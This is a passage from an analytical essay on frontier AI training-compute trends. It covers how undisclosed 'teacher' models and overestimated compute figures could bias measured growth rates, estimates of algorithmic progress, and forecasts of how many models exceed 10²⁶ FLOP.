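For example, Grok 4 is recorded at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it really used half that amount, and a hidden run used three times Grok 4's real compute, the hidden run would be 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The record would then be too low by a factor of 1.5, not 3. Without the hidden run, the record would be too high by a factor of 2.

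Since neither number is known, the honest way to report the trend is as a range with its assumptions stated. Take a two-year period that starts with an accurate record and has recorded growth of 4.4-fold a year. If the omission ratio at the end is between 1 and 3, and the overestimation factor is between 1 and 2, the correction is between 0.5 and 3. Its square root gives the effect on annual growth:

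Low: 4.4 × √0.5 ≈ 3.1-fold a year

High: 4.4 × √3 ≈ 7.6-fold a year

One could then report 4.4-fold recorded growth, with a range of 3.1-fold to 7.6-fold to account for missing and overestimated runs. The limits of this range come from assumptions, so it isn't a confidence interval and should be kept separate from the statistical interval. The statistical interval gets narrower as Epoch AI adds models, but the range for missing and overestimated runs narrows only when developers disclose more.

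### The slowdown after GPT-4

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the next two and a half years used less than three times as much. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied training compute by about 56 over that period.

The largest models stayed closer to the trend. Grok 4, from July 2025, used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, which works out to 3.9-fold growth a year. Epoch AI explains the difference by saying that the models with the most compute weren't necessarily the best. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used a lot of compute but didn't clearly beat its competitors.

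The record for the largest run had seemed to stall before that, too. At the end of January 2025, Gemini 1.0 Ultra was still the largest recorded run, with 2.4 times GPT-4's compute, so growth since GPT-4 had averaged only 1.6-fold a year. Grok 3 came out less than three weeks later and raised the average to 4.3-fold. Grok 4 then set another record, but no larger run had been recorded by September 2026, and the average since GPT-4 had fallen back to about 2.5-fold. Gaps of more than a year between records are therefore not unusual, and the earlier gap ended with an ordinary release, Grok 3.

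Epoch AI attributes the slowdown to developers moving their effort to post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made it at least as useful to triple the small post-training budget as to triple the large pretraining budget. This made possible the tenfold saving in pretraining mentioned earlier.

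GPT-5 is Epoch AI's main example. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but it very likely used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023, so OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released it in August 2025.

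A smaller final run didn't mean OpenAI was using less compute overall. Epoch AI cites projections that the company's spending on research compute would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Chips were also scarce. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them. It would probably have used about half the company's chips for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible". He didn't expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027.

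The hidden-teacher explanation is that developers kept training larger models but used them internally to teach the ones they sold. To account for the whole slowdown since Grok 4, the largest hidden run would have to have reached about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, assuming fivefold annual growth from July 2025. That is an omission ratio of 6.5. It is also about the most compute that New Carlisle, the largest known site at the end of 2025, could have supplied in 100 days, even using 8-bit arithmetic and doing no other work.

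It is more plausible that the slowdown is partly real and partly an effect of missing data. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales of AI computing power are growing 2.5-fold per year. If the largest training runs had grown only that fast since Grok 4, the largest would have reached about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, and the omission ratio would be about 3.

The two explanations make different predictions:

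| Evidence | If developers moved to post-training | If developers hid larger teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining losses of released models | Change little while ability scores rise | Can be lower than the models' own compute would explain |
| Use of research compute | Mostly experiments and post-training | Includes at least one very large final run |
| Later releases | Larger runs appear once post-training gets expensive | Released models can stay small for as long as teaching works |
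| Later disclosures | No large runs from the quiet period | Large runs that finished before their students |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost equal losses but steeply rising ability scores, which fits the first explanation. But a teacher that only generated examples for post-training would produce the same pattern. The timing also fits the first explanation, since Epoch AI finds that reasoning models brought a one-time jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. However, developers also began using more compute to run the models at about the same time, so the jump doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

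GPT-5 is weak evidence for a hidden run. Epoch AI mentions that OpenAI could have distilled a larger model into a smaller one to make it faster and cheaper to serve. But if GPT-5 did have a larger teacher, an obvious candidate is GPT-4.5, which is already in the database. If so, GPT-5's figure might understate the compute needed to produce its abilities, but no run would be missing from the trend.

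Epoch AI also predicted that the move to post-training would be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and then tripling post-training would double the run's total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. GPT-6.2 Astra has a much better pretraining loss than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI hasn't published Astra's training compute, so the prediction remains untested.

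*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's training compute, along with performance data for released and unreleased models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain why Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. This counts against a sudden increase in hidden training as the cause. It doesn't rule out a hidden teacher, because a company whose unreleased runs had grown at a steady rate would show no such increase. Outsiders also can't check the finding in detail because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

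### Estimates of algorithmic progress

An estimate of algorithmic progress that counts only a student's own training credits better methods with work that the teacher's compute did.

The size of the error depends on the time between the student and the older model it matches. Let k be the student's teacher-inclusive compute divided by its own training compute, and let t be the number of years between the models. Then

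corrected annual gain = apparent annual gain / k^(1/t)

A student that matches a two-year-old model with one-ninth of the compute suggests that methods become three times as efficient each year. Suppose that including the teacher multiplies the student's compute by k. If k is 2, the corrected gain is 2.1-fold a year, and if k is 4, it is 1.5-fold. If k is 9, there has been no gain. Over ten years, a k of 4 would reduce a threefold annual gain only to 2.6-fold, so a missing teacher distorts comparisons over short periods the most.

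Choosing k is the difficult part. For Llama 4 Maverick, including all of Behemoth's training gives a k of about 25, and adding Behemoth's forward passes gives up to 30. These are upper limits and probably far too high, for the reasons given earlier.

Missing teachers probably have little effect on the best-known long-run estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Teachers trained after 2023 can't have affected the estimate, but they could affect an update that relied on recent student models.

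Another approach avoids the problem by retraining older model designs with and without particular improvements. The researchers do all the training themselves, so they know how much compute each version used and whether it had a teacher. But they can measure only the improvements they test, and they have to extrapolate from small experiments to frontier-sized runs. If an improvement helps more at larger scale, as Davidson warns it may, an error in the estimated size of frontier runs changes the result.

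Missing runs can also distort estimates of how much progress comes from compute and how much from methods. If recorded compute grows 4.4-fold a year and methods improve 2.7-fold, the combined effect equals that of about 12 times as much compute with unchanged methods. If researchers had inferred that 12-fold total from the models' abilities, and compute had really grown 7.6-fold once hidden training was included, methods would account for only 1.6-fold. Overestimating compute has the opposite effect. If outsiders have overestimated the compute used to train Claude models, as McCandlish says, they have given Anthropic's methods too little credit.

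### Forecasts of how many models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP

A missing teacher matters much less to a count of large models, because it is only one model. But forecasts of these counts depend on the size of the largest run, so a missing teacher can affect the forecasts indirectly.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and over 200 by 2030. Epoch AI first projects the compute of the largest run from investment, hardware prices and training time. It then uses past data to estimate how other models' compute is distributed relative to the largest, samples models from that distribution, and counts those above the threshold. Models built from the same pretraining run count as one.

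Kumar and Manning start from the total supply of AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast is 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026 (90% interval 12 to 38) and 81 by the end of 2028 (90% interval 45 to 148).

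Both forecasts exclude models unknown outside their developer. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period are likely to be publicly known, an assumption that a hidden teacher would break. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, a hidden teacher's compute belongs with the compute for experiments and serving users, not in the share for released models.

If five developers each had one secret teacher above 10²⁶ FLOP, a complete count would be five higher. An error that affected many models at once would change the count more. Kumar and Manning's median counts are 7, 24 and 47 models for the ends of 2025, 2026 and 2027. A factor of 3 in compute corresponds to about nine months of growth, so shifting these medians by nine months gives an estimate of the effect of a threefold error. The count for the end of 2026 would rise from 24 to about 40 if every model had used three times its recorded compute,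 and would fall to about 10 if every recorded figure were three times too high.

The table behind Epoch AI's trend since 2010 ends in September 2025 and has only three models above 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. That is the low end of Kumar and Manning's interval of 3 to 11 for the end of 2025. A low count could mean that developers were hiding large models, hadn't disclosed enough for an estimate, or were training fewer large models than expected. McCandlish's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 were below 10²⁶ FLOP supports the last explanation for Anthropic.

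A missing teacher would have a much larger effect on rules that define large models relative to the biggest run. For 2026, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 15 new models with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date, and 7 with at least about a third. If a regulator using the one-tenth rule discovered a teacher trained with about three times the compute of the largest known run, the cutoff would roughly triple. About eight models would then qualify, including the teacher, and roughly half of those previously covered would drop out.
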